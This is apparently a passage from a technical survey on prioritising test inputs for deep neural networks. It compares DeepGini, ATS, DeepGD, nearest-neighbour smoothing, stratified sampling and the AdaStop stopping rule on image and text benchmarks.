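Testers of ordinary software already had a technique for this, adaptive random testing, which Chen, Leung and Mak introduced in 2004. It relies on the observation that the inputs on which a program fails tend to lie close together. If a test passes, similar tests will probably pass too, so the next test should be far from it.

In the most common version, the tester draws a few random candidates, measures how far each is from the nearest test already run, and runs the farthest one. Suppose a program takes a number from 0 to 100 and has passed its tests on 20 and 80. If the candidates are 25, 50 and 77, their distances are 5, 30 and 3, so the tester runs 50.

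Varied tests can find faults with fewer runs. In *Test Set Diameter* (2015), Feldt and colleagues measured the variety of a whole set of tests and tried the measure on a small program with planted faults. Sets chosen for variety reached 95% of the fault coverage with 45% fewer tests than sets chosen at random. This was only one program, and a greedy algorithm did substantially better than either method.

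Spreading out the tests also has a limited benefit, because without further information about where the failures are, no method can do much better than halve the number of tests that random testing needs. Suppose a program fails on a single block of inputs that makes up 1% of the range, and nobody knows where the block is. Random testing needs 100 tests on average to hit it. Evenly spaced tests, run in any order, need about 50, because each test rules out at most another 1% of the possible positions.

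Arcuri and Briand criticized the technique in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness?* (2011), arguing that earlier studies had relied on simulations or on programs that failed unrealistically often. In their experiments on 3,727 deliberately altered programs, calculating the distances took so long that plain random testing usually found failures sooner. Even with a small, fixed number of tests, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure.

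Defenders of the technique reply that faster algorithms avoid many of the distance calculations, and that the overhead matters little when running or checking a test takes a lot of time or effort. Mao, Song and Chen acknowledge that existing versions have a heavy overhead, and reduce it for deep learning systems by first dividing the tests into groups with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

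The objection about speed is weaker when labels are scarce. With ten candidates per choice, selecting $n$ tests takes about $5n^2$ distance calculations. A program that fails once in a million runs might need a million tests, which would take about five trillion calculations. A tester who can label only 500 images needs about 1.25 million, which a computer can do quickly.

The objection about effectiveness is harder to answer. Errors are common in the networks used in this research, so finding one is easy, but finding many different ones is difficult. A more varied sample also doesn't tend to contain a higher share of mispredictions. Researchers have responded by selecting inputs for both variety and uncertainty.

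### Varying the network's answers

Adaptive test selection (ATS) selects tests for variety in the network's output probabilities. *Adaptive Test Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) lists adaptive random testing among its keywords. Gao, Feng and one of their co-authors had also worked on DeepGini.

ATS runs the network on the pool, records the output probabilities for each input, and builds the selection step by step. At each step it measures how much each candidate differs from the set chosen so far. Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe this measure as a coverage score for "fault patterns", which ATS derives from the differences between output vectors. ATS is more likely to select a candidate if its pattern isn't yet covered and the network is uncertain about it. Each addition changes the covered patterns, so ATS has to compare the remaining candidates with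 the enlarged set.

A simplified example shows why selection needs both properties. Suppose a network classifies images of digits as "4", "9" or "7", and the tester has already selected image A. The last column gives half the sum of the absolute differences between each image's probabilities and A's.

| Image | "4" | "9" | "7" | Gini score | Difference from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.585 | 0 |
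| B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.577 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.545 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.52 |

DeepGini would select B next, although B probably repeats the confusion between 4 and 9 that A exposed. A method based only on variety would select D, which the network has probably classified correctly. Multiplying the two columns gives 0.017 for B, 0.218 for C and 0.031 for D, so a combined method selects C and exposes a possible confusion between 9 and 7. ATS uses its coverage score instead of this product but makes the same kind of trade-off.

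Gao and colleagues compared ATS with various kinds of neuron coverage on four networks and four datasets. They report that ATS was significantly better at finding errors and at choosing data for retraining. Coverage is a weak baseline, though, since it often does no better than random choice.

The results are less impressive against uncertainty scores. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, ATS found slightly fewer mispredictions than DeepGini. Counting mispredictions doesn't measure variety, but ATS also did poorly when Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted distinct faults, estimated by clustering. It beat top probability in only two of 18 comparisons and DeepGini in seven of 18.

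ATS had a clear advantage when Hu and colleagues filled a pool with uncertain but correctly classified images. A method that limits how many similar outputs it selects will probably pick fewer misleading images of any one kind.

However, the outputs only partly show why an error occurred. A badly blurred 4 and a 4 with an unusual shape may both get probabilities of 0.5 for "4" and 0.45 for "9". ATS would treat them as near-duplicates, although they may expose different weaknesses.

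### Variety in the images themselves

DeepGD measures variety from the content of the images. It uses VGG-16, the ready-made image network mentioned earlier, to turn each image into a list of features, and rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1. The lists for a selection $S$ form a matrix $F$ with one row per image. The geometric diversity of the selection is

$$GD(S) = \det(FF^T)$$

where $F^T$ is $F$ with its rows and columns swapped, and $\det$ is the determinant. Geometrically, each image is an arrow in the space of features. Two arrows span a parallelogram, three span a slanted box, and the determinant is the square of that area or volume. Similar images have arrows that point in nearly the same direction, so the shape they span is thin.

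For two arrows of length 1 with an angle $\theta$ between them,

$$FF^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \cos\theta \\ \cos\theta & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad GD = 1 - \cos^2\theta$$

At 90 degrees the cosine is 0 and the diversity is 1. At 30 degrees the squared cosine is 0.75, so the diversity is 0.25. Two identical images have an angle of zero and a diversity of zero. In a larger selection, one exact duplicate makes the whole score zero.

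The diversity score also depends on the arrows' lengths. Doubling the length of one arrow without changing its direction multiplies the score by four. DeepGD rescales the features but does not make all the arrows the same length, so an image with many strong features can raise the score without being especially unlike the others.

The determinant is also zero whenever a selection contains more images than there are features, just as three arrows drawn on a flat sheet of paper enclose no volume. The fault estimate uses 512 VGG-16 features for each image. If DeepGD uses the same 512, every selection of 513 or more images scores zero, so the score can't distinguish a varied selection from a repetitive one. The largest selection in the DeepGD experiments was 500 images. A tester who needs a larger one could select in batches, or add a small positive number to each diagonal entry of $FF^T$, which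 keeps the determinant above zero.

### Searching for a good selection

DeepGD looks for sets of images with both high geometric diversity and a high average Gini score. There are more than $10^{241}$ ways to choose 100 images from 10,000, too many to try them all, so it searches with NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm for problems with several goals.

The search begins with 700 random selections, each as large as the labelling budget. It then combines and alters them for 300 rounds, keeping the better ones each time.

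To combine two selections, DeepGD sorts each by Gini score and cuts both at the same random point. Suppose one selection has images with Gini scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another has 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Each averages 0.45. If the cut comes after the second image, the front parts form a selection with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, which averages 0.65. The back parts form another, which averages 0.25 and will probably drop out of the search. If an image appears twice in a new selection, DeepGD replaces the duplicate with a random image.

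This step, called crossover, pushes the search towards uncertain images. The next step, mutation, also takes variety into account. DeepGD finds the 2% of a selection's images with the lowest Gini scores and calculates how much geometric diversity the selection would lose without each one. It then replaces the half that contribute least with random images from the pool. In a selection of 100, it compares the two least uncertain images and replaces the one that adds less variety. It compares only these few images because diversity is slow to compute.

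With 100 labels and a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, the full method had a fault detection rate of 59.7%. The rate fell to 54% with an ordinary crossover and to 49% with an ordinary mutation. DeepGini, which simply sorts the images by Gini score, also reached 54%, so the search needed both special operators to beat it. On Fashion-MNIST, all four simplified versions of the search scored below DeepGini.

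### Choosing between uncertainty and variety

The search ends with a set of selections rather than a single best one. One selection dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. Suppose selection P has an average Gini score of 0.60 and a diversity of 5, Q has 0.55 and 9, and R has 0.50 and 8. Q dominates R, but neither P nor Q dominates the other. The selections that no other selection dominates form the Pareto front.

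DeepGD picks one of them using what Aghababaeyan and colleagues call the knee point. It takes the highest diversity and the highest average Gini score found anywhere on the front and combines them into an ideal point, which usually no real selection reaches. It then chooses the selection closest to that point:

$$\sqrt{(GD_{\max} - GD(S))^2 + (Gini_{\max} - Gini(S))^2}$$

The scales of the two scores can affect this choice. With ten classes, an average Gini score can't exceed 0.9, while the *DeepGD* paper gives example geometric diversity scores of 13.20 for four similar digits and 18.28 for four varied ones. In the published formula, a small relative difference in diversity could therefore outweigh a large difference in uncertainty. In the example above, the ideal point is 0.60 and 9, so the unscaled formula chooses Q by a wide margin, almost entirely because of its diversity. Anyone who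 implements the method should put the two scores on a common scale first.

### How many more faults does DeepGD find?

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared DeepGD with nine other methods on six combinations of network and dataset, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They selected 100, 300 or 500 images from each test set and repeated each randomized method ten times. The table shows the average fault detection rate over the six combinations.

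| Method | 100 labels | 300 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.8% | 20.7% | 30.8% |
| Distance-based surprise adequacy | 30.2% | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| DeepGini | 42.3% | 53.7% | 67.8% |
| ATS | 42.5% | 54.0% | 66.5% |
| Top probability | 44.2% | 55.8% | 70.2% |
| DeepGD | 47.3% | 58.2% | 72.0% |

DeepGD came first or tied for first in all 18 comparisons, but it led the second-best method by at most four percentage points. Random choice was far behind. Across the six networks, DeepGD exposed a total of about 278 estimated faults with 100 labels per network, while random choice exposed about 265 with 500 labels per network. Top probability did nearly as well as DeepGD, exposing 260 with 100 labels per network.

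The DeepGini row shows how much variety contributes, because the top of DeepGini's ordering is the best possible selection when the average Gini score is the only goal. Adding geometric diversity raised the fault detection rate by between four and five points. But switching from the Gini score to top probability, which takes no extra computation, achieved about half of that gain at the two larger budgets. A version of DeepGD that used top probability instead of the Gini score might do better still, and would be easy to test.

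DeepGD's lead is often small when counted in faults. With 300 labels, DeepGD found an average of 109.6 faults in the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, and top probability found 101. On each of the other five networks, DeepGD found fewer than three more faults than the next-best method, and on the two MNIST networks the difference was one fault or less.

The result also varies from run to run. At both 100 and 300 labels, the worst of DeepGD's ten runs scored below the best competing method on three of the six networks. Aghababaeyan and colleagues report that DeepGD's advantage over ATS, DeepGini and top probability is statistically significant across the 18 comparisons, but these comparisons are not independent because each network appears three times, once for each budget.

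The DeepGD paper concludes that DeepGD is the only method it can confidently recommend, because the second-best method changes from one network to another. This concern is reasonable. On one MNIST network, a tester with 300 labels would have found 44% of the faults using DeepGini and 54% using DeepGD, although top probability would have found 53%.

Assuming that top probability finds new faults at a steady rate between 300 and 500 labels, it would need about 340 labels to find as many faults as DeepGD finds with 300. In a hospital, a radiologist would have about 40 fewer scans to examine.

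The saving requires little computing time on datasets of this size. DeepGD took between 200 and 850 seconds, depending on the dataset and the budget, compared with about five seconds for DeepGini or top probability. Fourteen minutes of computing is worthwhile for 40 diagnoses if the extra clusters really are different faults.

### Does the shared use of VGG-16 explain the lead?

DeepGD and the fault estimate both rely on VGG-16 features, which may bias the comparison in DeepGD's favour. Suppose blurring causes a network to misclassify both a white cat and a brown cat. VGG-16 may place the two images far apart because of their colour. DeepGD is then more likely to select both, and the estimate is more likely to count them as two faults, although they have one cause. Since DeepGD usually leads by only one or two points, even a small bias could account for its whole lead.

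The results for ATS suggest that variety in these features isn't enough by itself. When Aghababaeyan and colleagues scored the selections by geometric diversity, DeepGD's were always the most varied, while ATS's came second in 12 of 18 cases and DeepGini's came last in 11. Yet ATS exposed about as many faults as DeepGini, and fewer than top probability. These results don't rule out that variety helped DeepGD, because ATS may have selected fewer mispredictions, which would have cancelled the benefit of its more varied images.

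Retraining can test the selections without relying on the clusters. For each method, Aghababaeyan and colleagues added the 300 selected images to the training data, retrained the network, and measured its accuracy on rotated, sheared, zoomed, blurred, and lightened or darkened copies of the test images. DeepGD's selection improved accuracy the most on all six networks.

| Dataset and network | DeepGD's gain (points) | Best gain among the other methods (points) |
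|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 6.85 | 5.35 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 6.18 | 5.97 |
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 14.76 | 13.24 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 15.82 | 13.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 1.26 | 0.63 |

This is the best evidence that DeepGD's variety has some value that doesn't depend on how the faults were counted. It is hard to say how much, because the comparison leaves out random choice and the researchers deliberately trained some networks a little poorly to leave room for improvement. Adding 300 images to MNIST's 60,000 raised LeNet-1's accuracy on the original test set by at least 10 points with every method, so most of that gain probably came from the further training.

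The altered pictures were also made from the same test set as the selected images. On SVHN, copies of the 300 selected images make up about 1.2% of the altered pictures, and DeepGD improved accuracy by only 1.26 points. The retrained network may simply have learned to recognise those images.

Research on active learning, in which developers repeatedly choose new data to label while they train a network, gives some support for combining uncertainty with variety. In a study cited by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues compared 19 active-learning methods and found that those combining the two generally guided retraining better than those using either alone. One of the better methods, BADGE, describes each input by the change it would cause in the network's last layer during training, without using VGG-16. It then groups these descriptions and picks from different groups. However,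 the study gives little evidence of how many distinct faults a selection exposes.

The most direct test would be to keep DeepGD's selections and count the faults again with features from a different image network. A better test would use errors with known causes, such as the altered driver images in the study by Attaoui and colleagues. If DeepGD still exposed more causes than top probability, the shared features could not explain the result.

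In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, an independent team, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), compared 15 methods on images, text and Android apps across 1,640 experimental scenarios. They counted both mispredictions and clusters of mispredictions, and checked how well clusters match faults before choosing how to form them. Geometric diversity was one of the 15 methods, but DeepGD and ATS were not, so the study doesn't show whether DeepGD's lead is real.

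Geometric diversity may also be useful for estimating a network's accuracy. Methods that encourage variety gave better estimates than methods designed to estimate accuracy. This makes sense if a varied sample represents the whole pool well, and it fits the earlier finding that variety alone doesn't select more errors.

### Cheaper ways to spread the labels

DeepGD becomes less practical as the pool grows. *SETS: A Simple yet Effective DNN Test Selection Approach* (2026) describes searches with several goals as effective but limited on large datasets by their long running times, and proposes a simpler method with the same two goals as DeepGD. DATIS, the distance-based method described earlier, avoids a genetic search by ranking the inputs and then dropping those that probably repeat a fault.

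*Multiple-boundary clustering and prioritization to promote neural network retraining* (2021) describes MCP, a method that groups inputs by the class boundary they lie near, then takes inputs for labelling evenly from every group. For example, an image to which a network gives nearly equal scores for "4" and "9" lies near the boundary between those two classes.

Ten classes form 45 pairs, so if each pair has its own area, a tester with a budget of 90 images would label two from each area. Images that could be a 4 or a 9 can't fill the selection, even if there are hundreds of them and the network is most uncertain about those. The grouping needs no separate image network and no search through thousands of possible selections, and the paper reports that MCP was faster than the methods it was compared with.

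However, a boundary is only a rough substitute for a fault. An open loop and a slanted stroke might both make a 9 look like a 4, and MCP would group them together. Blurring might cause errors at all 45 boundaries, and MCP would then use labels on the same cause at each one. Dividing labels equally among the boundaries can also waste them on pairs of classes that the network almost never confuses, such as frogs and trucks.

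The experiments on MCP tested it as a way to choose retraining data, so they don't show how many distinct faults it exposes. Across three networks and 33 simulated testing contexts, MCP improved the retrained networks significantly more than competing methods did. But in a 2026 comparison that included MCP, Zhang and colleagues found that other methods outperformed those designed for retraining.

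## How much better than random testing are these methods?

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. They chose the networks, the pool and the settings of the competing methods, and each choice can favour the new method even if nobody intends it. Results are therefore more convincing when someone else runs the method.

Comparing studies requires a common scale. The share of the possible gain over random order, whose expected APFD is 0.5, corrects for differences in error rate:

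$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{APFD} - 0.5}{\text{APFD}_{\text{best}} - 0.5}$$

Random order scores 0% on average and a perfect order scores 100%. The conversion can greatly change how two results compare. DeepGini scored 0.735 on film reviews in Weiss and Tonella's replication. *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection* (Bao, Sha and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.736 for a version of its own method on photographs of objects. The two gains over random order are nearly equal, but the highest possible scores differ. The review network mispredicts about 16% of its inputs, so a perfect order would score about 0.92. The photograph network mispredicts about 39%, so a perfect order would score only 0.80. DeepGini therefore achieved 56% of the possible gain and the other method 78%.

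### A replication with 32,200 networks

Weiss and Tonella repeated the first DeepGini experiments with code that they wrote without looking at the original, so that they wouldn't copy its bugs. They trained 100 networks for each of four case studies: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the IMDB film reviews, which replaced SVHN so that the study would include text. They tested these 400 networks and retrained them on the inputs that each method selected, which produced another 31,800 networks.

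There were eight test sets, two for each case study: an ordinary one and one that added an equal number of corrupted inputs. Feng and colleagues had used adversarial images for their harder test sets. Weiss and Tonella argue that this gave DeepGini an unfair advantage, because many attacks stop altering an image once a wrong class becomes more probable than the right one. The two classes are then nearly tied, which any score based on the output probabilities will detect. They instead corrupted images with noise, blur, rotation and similar changes, and reviews with simulated autocorrection mistakes, poor translation and typing errors.

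They compared 39 methods: DeepGini, 24 coverage rankings, ten methods based on surprise adequacy, and four other uncertainty scores (top probability, margin, entropy, and Monte Carlo dropout with 200 runs per input). The table shows average APFD. The coverage column gives the best of the eight coverage rankings in the paper's main table, and the last column estimates the best possible score from the networks' average accuracy.

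| Test set | DeepGini | Top probability | Monte Carlo dropout | Distance-based surprise adequacy | Best coverage ranking | DeepGini's share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.925 | 0.569 | 97% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.837 | 0.767 | 0.505 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.709 | 0.708 | – | 0.612 | 0.504 | 60% |
| IMDB | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.604 | 0.662 | 0.601 | 56% |
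| MNIST with corrupted images | 0.878 | 0.881 | 0.906 | 0.697 | 0.704 | 81% |
| Fashion-MNIST with corrupted images | 0.724 | 0.723 | 0.731 | 0.715 | 0.596 | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 with corrupted images | 0.689 | 0.688 | – | 0.579 | 0.508 | 58% |
| IMDB with corrupted reviews | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.566 | 0.652 | 0.540 | 47% |

DeepGini beat the coverage and surprise rankings on all eight test sets, which confirms the main result of the original paper. The two studies agree closely on the size of the effect for ordinary MNIST images, where Feng and colleagues' score also converts to 97% of the possible gain. On the harder MNIST pools, the share was 98% with their adversarial images but only 81% with the corrupted ones.

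The replication also showed no measurable benefit from the Gini formula itself, since entropy and margin were always within 0.01 of DeepGini. Weiss and Tonella tested every pair of methods across the 100 networks and found no significant differences between DeepGini, top probability and entropy. Dropout was the best method on the corrupted images of digits and clothes, but it trailed by more than 0.12 on both sets of reviews. It also took 221 seconds to rank an MNIST test set, compared with about one second for DeepGini and almost 18 minutes for distance-based surprise adequacy.

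The study is less informative about k-multisection coverage. Weiss and Tonella divided each neuron's range into only two sections, because the versions with 1,000 or more didn't finish in a reasonable time.

### Does better selection help retraining?

Weiss and Tonella also repeated the retraining experiment and added a random baseline, which the original lacked. They split each test set into two parts, selected inputs from one part for retraining, and measured accuracy on the other.

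On ordinary data, no method in the main table beat random selection by more than 0.3 percentage points. On the test sets with corrupted inputs, retraining on a random selection raised MNIST accuracy from 93.7% to 95.5%, and retraining on DeepGini's selection raised it to 96.4%. Across the four case studies, random selection achieved 62% to 76% of DeepGini's improvement. Dropout did slightly better than DeepGini on the corrupted digits and clothes, and distance-based surprise adequacy did slightly better on the corrupted reviews. K-multisection coverage did almost two percentage points worse than random selection on the digits and the clothes.

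A team that needs data for retraining therefore gets most of the benefit just by labelling inputs from the new conditions, even if it picks them at random. Weiss and Tonella point out that every method would have looked successful without the random baseline.

### A simpler alternative to TestRank

Bao and colleagues wanted to know whether a tester could learn from an input's neighbours without the thousands of labels that TestRank needs. Their method, nearest neighbour smoothing (NNS), finds the $k$ inputs in the pool that are most similar to $x$ and averages the network's probabilities for them. It then mixes this average with the probabilities for $x$ itself:

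$$\hat p(x) = \alpha\, p(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in N_k(x)} p(t)$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of neighbours. Bao and colleagues normally use ten neighbours and set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the neighbours count as much as the input. The tester then calculates the Gini score or any other uncertainty score from $\hat p(x)$.

In one of their examples, a network classifies a picture of a horse as "bird" with a probability of 0.99. The most similar pictures are also horses, which the network classifies correctly with probabilities of about 0.99. If the remaining probability in each case goes to the other animal, smoothing gives "bird" and "horse" about 0.5 each, and the Gini score rises from 0.02 to 0.50. Smoothing can also raise a needlessly low probability. The network gives a picture of an aeroplane a top probability of only 0.32, but its neighbours average 0.98, so the smoothed value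 is 0.65 and the picture moves down the order. Smoothing would not move the open-looped 9 from the earlier example, because its neighbours are 4s that the network classifies as "4" with high probability.

NNS can measure similarity using internal features from the network under test or from a separate image network trained without labels. Bao and colleagues tried both on five datasets, with three networks for each. The table averages APFD over the three networks, and both versions of NNS use the Gini score.

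| Dataset | DeepGini | TestRank | NNS, own features | NNS, separate network | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.933 | 0.911 | 0.954 | 0.949 | 0.981 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.819 | 0.835 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.926 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.695 | 0.742 | 0.710 | 0.748 | 0.836 |
| SVHN | 0.843 | 0.860 | 0.884 | 0.851 | 0.924 |
| STL-10 | 0.642 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.704 | 0.787 |

Bao and colleagues report that NNS had the highest score on 12 of the 15 networks and TestRank on the other three. But that count uses the best of eight versions of NNS for each network, and a tester has to choose one before seeing the results. With the Gini score, NNS beat TestRank on seven networks when it used the network's own features and on ten when it used those of the separate image network. This is still impressive, because TestRank had between 1,500 and 10,000 extra labels and NNS had none. NNS was also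 more than ten times faster.

Even plain DeepGini beat TestRank on four networks, including the most accurate ones for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. TestRank learns from known errors, so it may learn less when a network makes few of them.

### Later tests by other teams

The gain from smoothing was less reliable when other teams tested it in 2026. It lowered APFD on most of the unaltered test sets used by Li and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues had mixed results. Pool size may be one reason. Li and colleagues' image pools held between 5,000 and 26,032 images, while four of the five pools in Bao and colleagues' experiments held between 31,200 and 41,200. In those larger pools, an image's ten nearest neighbours were probably very similar to it. Smoothing with the network's own features helped least in Bao and colleagues' smallest pool, which held 6,000 STL-10 images.

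Li and colleagues ran 22 existing methods across 18 settings, ranked them within each setting, and averaged each method's ranks. They were promoting DuFP and shared an author with FAST, but had no obvious stake in how the other methods ranked. Margin and entropy averaged 5.8, DeepGini 6.3 and top probability 6.7. The newer methods designed to exploit particular causes of failure averaged between 5.8 and 10.7. The best of these, PRIMA, was tested in only nine of the settings.

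NSS, the method based on sensitive neurons, had far outscored DeepGini on its inventors' pool of altered images. But it came last among those newer methods when Li and colleagues tested it on unaltered images and more accurate networks.

| Unaltered test set | DeepGini | NSS |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.837 | 0.570 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.772 | 0.534 |
| SVHN | 0.887 | 0.541 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.869 | 0.674 |

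NSS beat DeepGini in three of 12 image settings, all with adversarial images. Its original lead was probably due in large part to how its inventors built the pool.

### When is random choice good enough?

Random selection can compete with selection by neuron coverage. In Li and colleagues' experiments, repeatedly picking the input that activates the most new neurons gave an APFD between 0.493 and 0.509 in all 18 settings. Sorting inputs by how many neurons they activate did worse than random order in eight of them.

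The same kind of sorting scored an APFD of only 0.265 on film reviews in Weiss and Tonella's study. Reversing an order changes its APFD to one minus the original, so starting with the reviews that activated the fewest neurons would have scored 0.735, the same as DeepGini. High activity seems to have been a sign of confident, correct predictions on those networks. But a tester without labels can't tell which direction is right. On Li and colleagues' SVHN network, sorting from most to least active scored 0.670, so reversing the order would have lowered the score.

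Very inaccurate networks also leave little room for improvement. Judging by the best possible APFD, Bao and colleagues' worst STL-10 network mispredicts about 46% of its pool. Random selection therefore finds an error with almost every second label, and even a perfect method can't find more than 2.2 times as many. On the three STL-10 networks, DeepGini achieved about half of the possible gain.

Random choice can even do better than DeepGini when a model is confident in its errors. In the experiments described earlier, random choice found 9% of the confident errors that Hu and colleagues planted, while DeepGini found none. DeepGini was also close to random order on three of Li and colleagues' four adversarial image pools. The exception was ImageNet-100, where its APFD was 0.843.

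Uncertainty rankings work less well on shifted data but are usually still of some use. In Bao and colleagues' results, DeepGini achieved a smaller share of the possible gain on corrupted images than on ordinary ones.

| Dataset | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 69% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 75% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58% | 51% |

The more of the pool a tester can label, the less any method can improve on random selection. If the tester can label half the pool, random selection finds half of the errors on average, so no method can find more than twice as many. At 80% of the pool, the limit is 1.25 times as many.

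### Stratified random sampling

Stratified random sampling can improve on plain random choice without ranking every input. The tester divides the pool into groups, called strata, such as predicted classes or confidence levels, and draws inputs at random from each one.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans and its network mispredicts 1,196 of them. The 2,000 scans with the least confident predictions contain 900 of these errors, and the other 8,000 contain 296. The hospital can label 500 scans. If it samples from the two groups in proportion to their size, it labels 100 scans from the less confident group and 400 from the more confident one, and finds about 60 errors on average. Simple random sampling would find the same number on average, but the number would vary a little more from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about seven instead of six.

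If the hospital instead takes 400 scans from the uncertain stratum and 100 from the confident one, it finds about 184 errors. About four of these are confident errors, which a ranking by uncertainty might never reach. The hospital can still estimate the overall error rate by weighting each stratum by its size:

$$0.2 \times 45\% + 0.8 \times 3.7\% \approx 12\%$$

*RiskBlend* cites SSOA, a method that stratifies inputs by confidence to estimate accuracy with few labels. But Weiss and Tonella, Bao and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all left stratified sampling out of their comparisons of error finding. It would be a useful baseline because it can use the same confidence scores as DeepGini while keeping some labels for confident predictions.

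### Why do published rankings disagree?

Differences in error rates explain some of the disagreement, and converting APFD to a share of the possible gain removes much of their effect. The choice of measure and budget can matter just as much. On MNIST, NNS with the network's own features raised the average APFD of the uncertainty scores by about two points on a 100-point scale. In the same experiment, it raised test relative coverage by 32%, averaged over budgets no larger than the number of errors. Testers usually have budgets this small, and the APFD figure doesn't describe them.

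The result also depends on what counts as an error. *RiskBlend* counts only regression faults, the errors introduced by an update. Its ranking uses both versions of a classifier and had a higher average APFD for these faults than every baseline in all 80 combinations of classifier and type of update on each dataset. The method's inventors reported this result, but a score based on one version would plausibly miss much of what changed.

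Studies that use the same corrupted dataset may still rank very different pools of images. Weiss and Tonella created a corrupted version of Fashion-MNIST, which Bao and colleagues and Li and colleagues reused. DeepGini's APFD was 0.724 in Weiss and Tonella's study, 0.579 in Bao's and 0.548 in Li's. Weiss and Tonella mixed the corrupted images with ordinary ones, so a method could score well partly by ranking the corrupted images first. The other two teams seem to have ranked corrupted images alone. Adversarial pools can differ even more, because some attacks stop as soon as the network makes an error and others continue until it gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

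Testing only one network per dataset is also risky. DeepGini beat TestRank by 0.949 to 0.901 on Bao and colleagues' first MNIST network, but lost by 0.909 to 0.932 on their third. A researcher who had trained only one of these networks could have concluded that either method was better, depending on which network it was. Li and colleagues repeated each experiment five times but used the same trained network for each dataset, so the repetitions don't show how much the results depend on training.

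Finally, a method can look poor because of how another team used it. The obvious way to use surprise adequacy is to label the most surprising inputs first. Surprise coverage instead divides the scores into bands and tries to select inputs from every band, so it also picks unsurprising inputs. On ordinary MNIST images, Weiss and Tonella report an APFD of 0.925 for the first approach with the distance-based score and roughly 0.65 for the second, although elsewhere they call the difference mild. Li and colleagues used surprise coverage, and their distance-based version never scored above 0.505. Liu and colleagues sorted inputs directly by distance-based surprise and did roughly as well as DeepGini. Li and colleagues' low scores are therefore evidence against surprise coverage, but not against using distance from the training data.

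## When should labelling stop, and what can the labelled inputs be used for?

A selection method ranks the inputs in a pool, but the tester still has to decide how many to label. Most studies fix this budget in advance, for example at 500 inputs or 10% of the pool. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that weighs the cost of the next label against the value of the error it might expose.

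### The break-even error rate

Suppose each label costs $c$ and each misprediction found is worth $v$. If $T$ labels have exposed $F(T)$ mispredictions, the net value of the testing so far is

$$V(T) = vF(T) - cT$$

Let $p$ be the chance that the network mispredicts the next input. Labelling that input costs $c$ and brings in $vp$ on average, so it is worth doing as long as

$$p > \frac{c}{v}$$

If a label costs one dollar and finding an error is worth 20 dollars, labelling breaks even when 5% of labelled inputs reveal errors. Cheaper labels or more dangerous errors lower this rate, so the tester keeps labelling for longer.

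Stopping the first time $p$ falls to $c/v$ is the best policy only if $p$ doesn't rise again. An uncertainty ranking roughly meets this condition because it puts the riskiest inputs first. Shen and colleagues found a clear downward trend in the error rate with DeepGini's ranking on three datasets, and no trend with random order.

The tester can't observe $p$, so AdaStop estimates it from the share of mispredictions among the latest 20 labelled inputs. Once 50 inputs are labelled, AdaStop stops as soon as that share is below $c/v$.

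The main experiment used a CIFAR-10 network that mispredicts 1,196 of 10,000 test images, the same figures as the example pool in earlier sections. With DeepGini's ranking and a break-even rate of 5%, AdaStop stopped after 2,348 labels (23.5% of the pool), having found 945 of the mispredictions (79.0%). At $1 per label and $20 per error, the net value was $16,552, compared with $13,920 for labelling everything. On five other combinations of network and dataset, AdaStop used between 8.6% and 30.3% of the labels and found between 65.1% and 84.0% of the mispredictions.

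### Does AdaStop stop too early?

AdaStop stopped at the same point for every threshold from 1% to 5%, probably because all these thresholds amount to the same rule, which is to stop when the last 20 labels contain no error. The share of errors among 20 labels can only be a multiple of 5%, so it is below any of these thresholds only when it is zero. This explanation is simpler than the one Shen and colleagues give, which is that the error rate drops sharply.

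Twenty correct predictions in a row are weak evidence of a low error rate. If the true rate is 10%, twice the break-even rate, 20 predictions are all correct with probability $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. AdaStop also checks again after every label, so it has many chances to stop by luck. At a constant error rate of 10%, a run of 20 correct predictions appears after 72 labels on average. Even at 20%, it takes only about 430 labels on average.

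The published results suggest that this happened on CIFAR-10. Shen and colleagues also tried a version that waits for five more labels after the share first drops and continues if the share rises again. Judging by the published totals, this version labelled 413 more images and found 76 more mispredictions. The error rate just after AdaStop's stopping point was therefore about 18%, more than three times the break-even rate.

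When inputs are labelled in random order, the error rate stays at about 12%, so by the formula above the tester should label the whole pool. AdaStop instead stopped after about 110 labels on average, when it had found 1.2% of the mispredictions.

The table compares the stopping rules on the same network, all with DeepGini's ranking.

| Stop when | Labels used | Mispredictions found | Net value (dollars) |
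|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% errors in the last 20 labels (default) | 23.5% | 79.0% | 16,552 |
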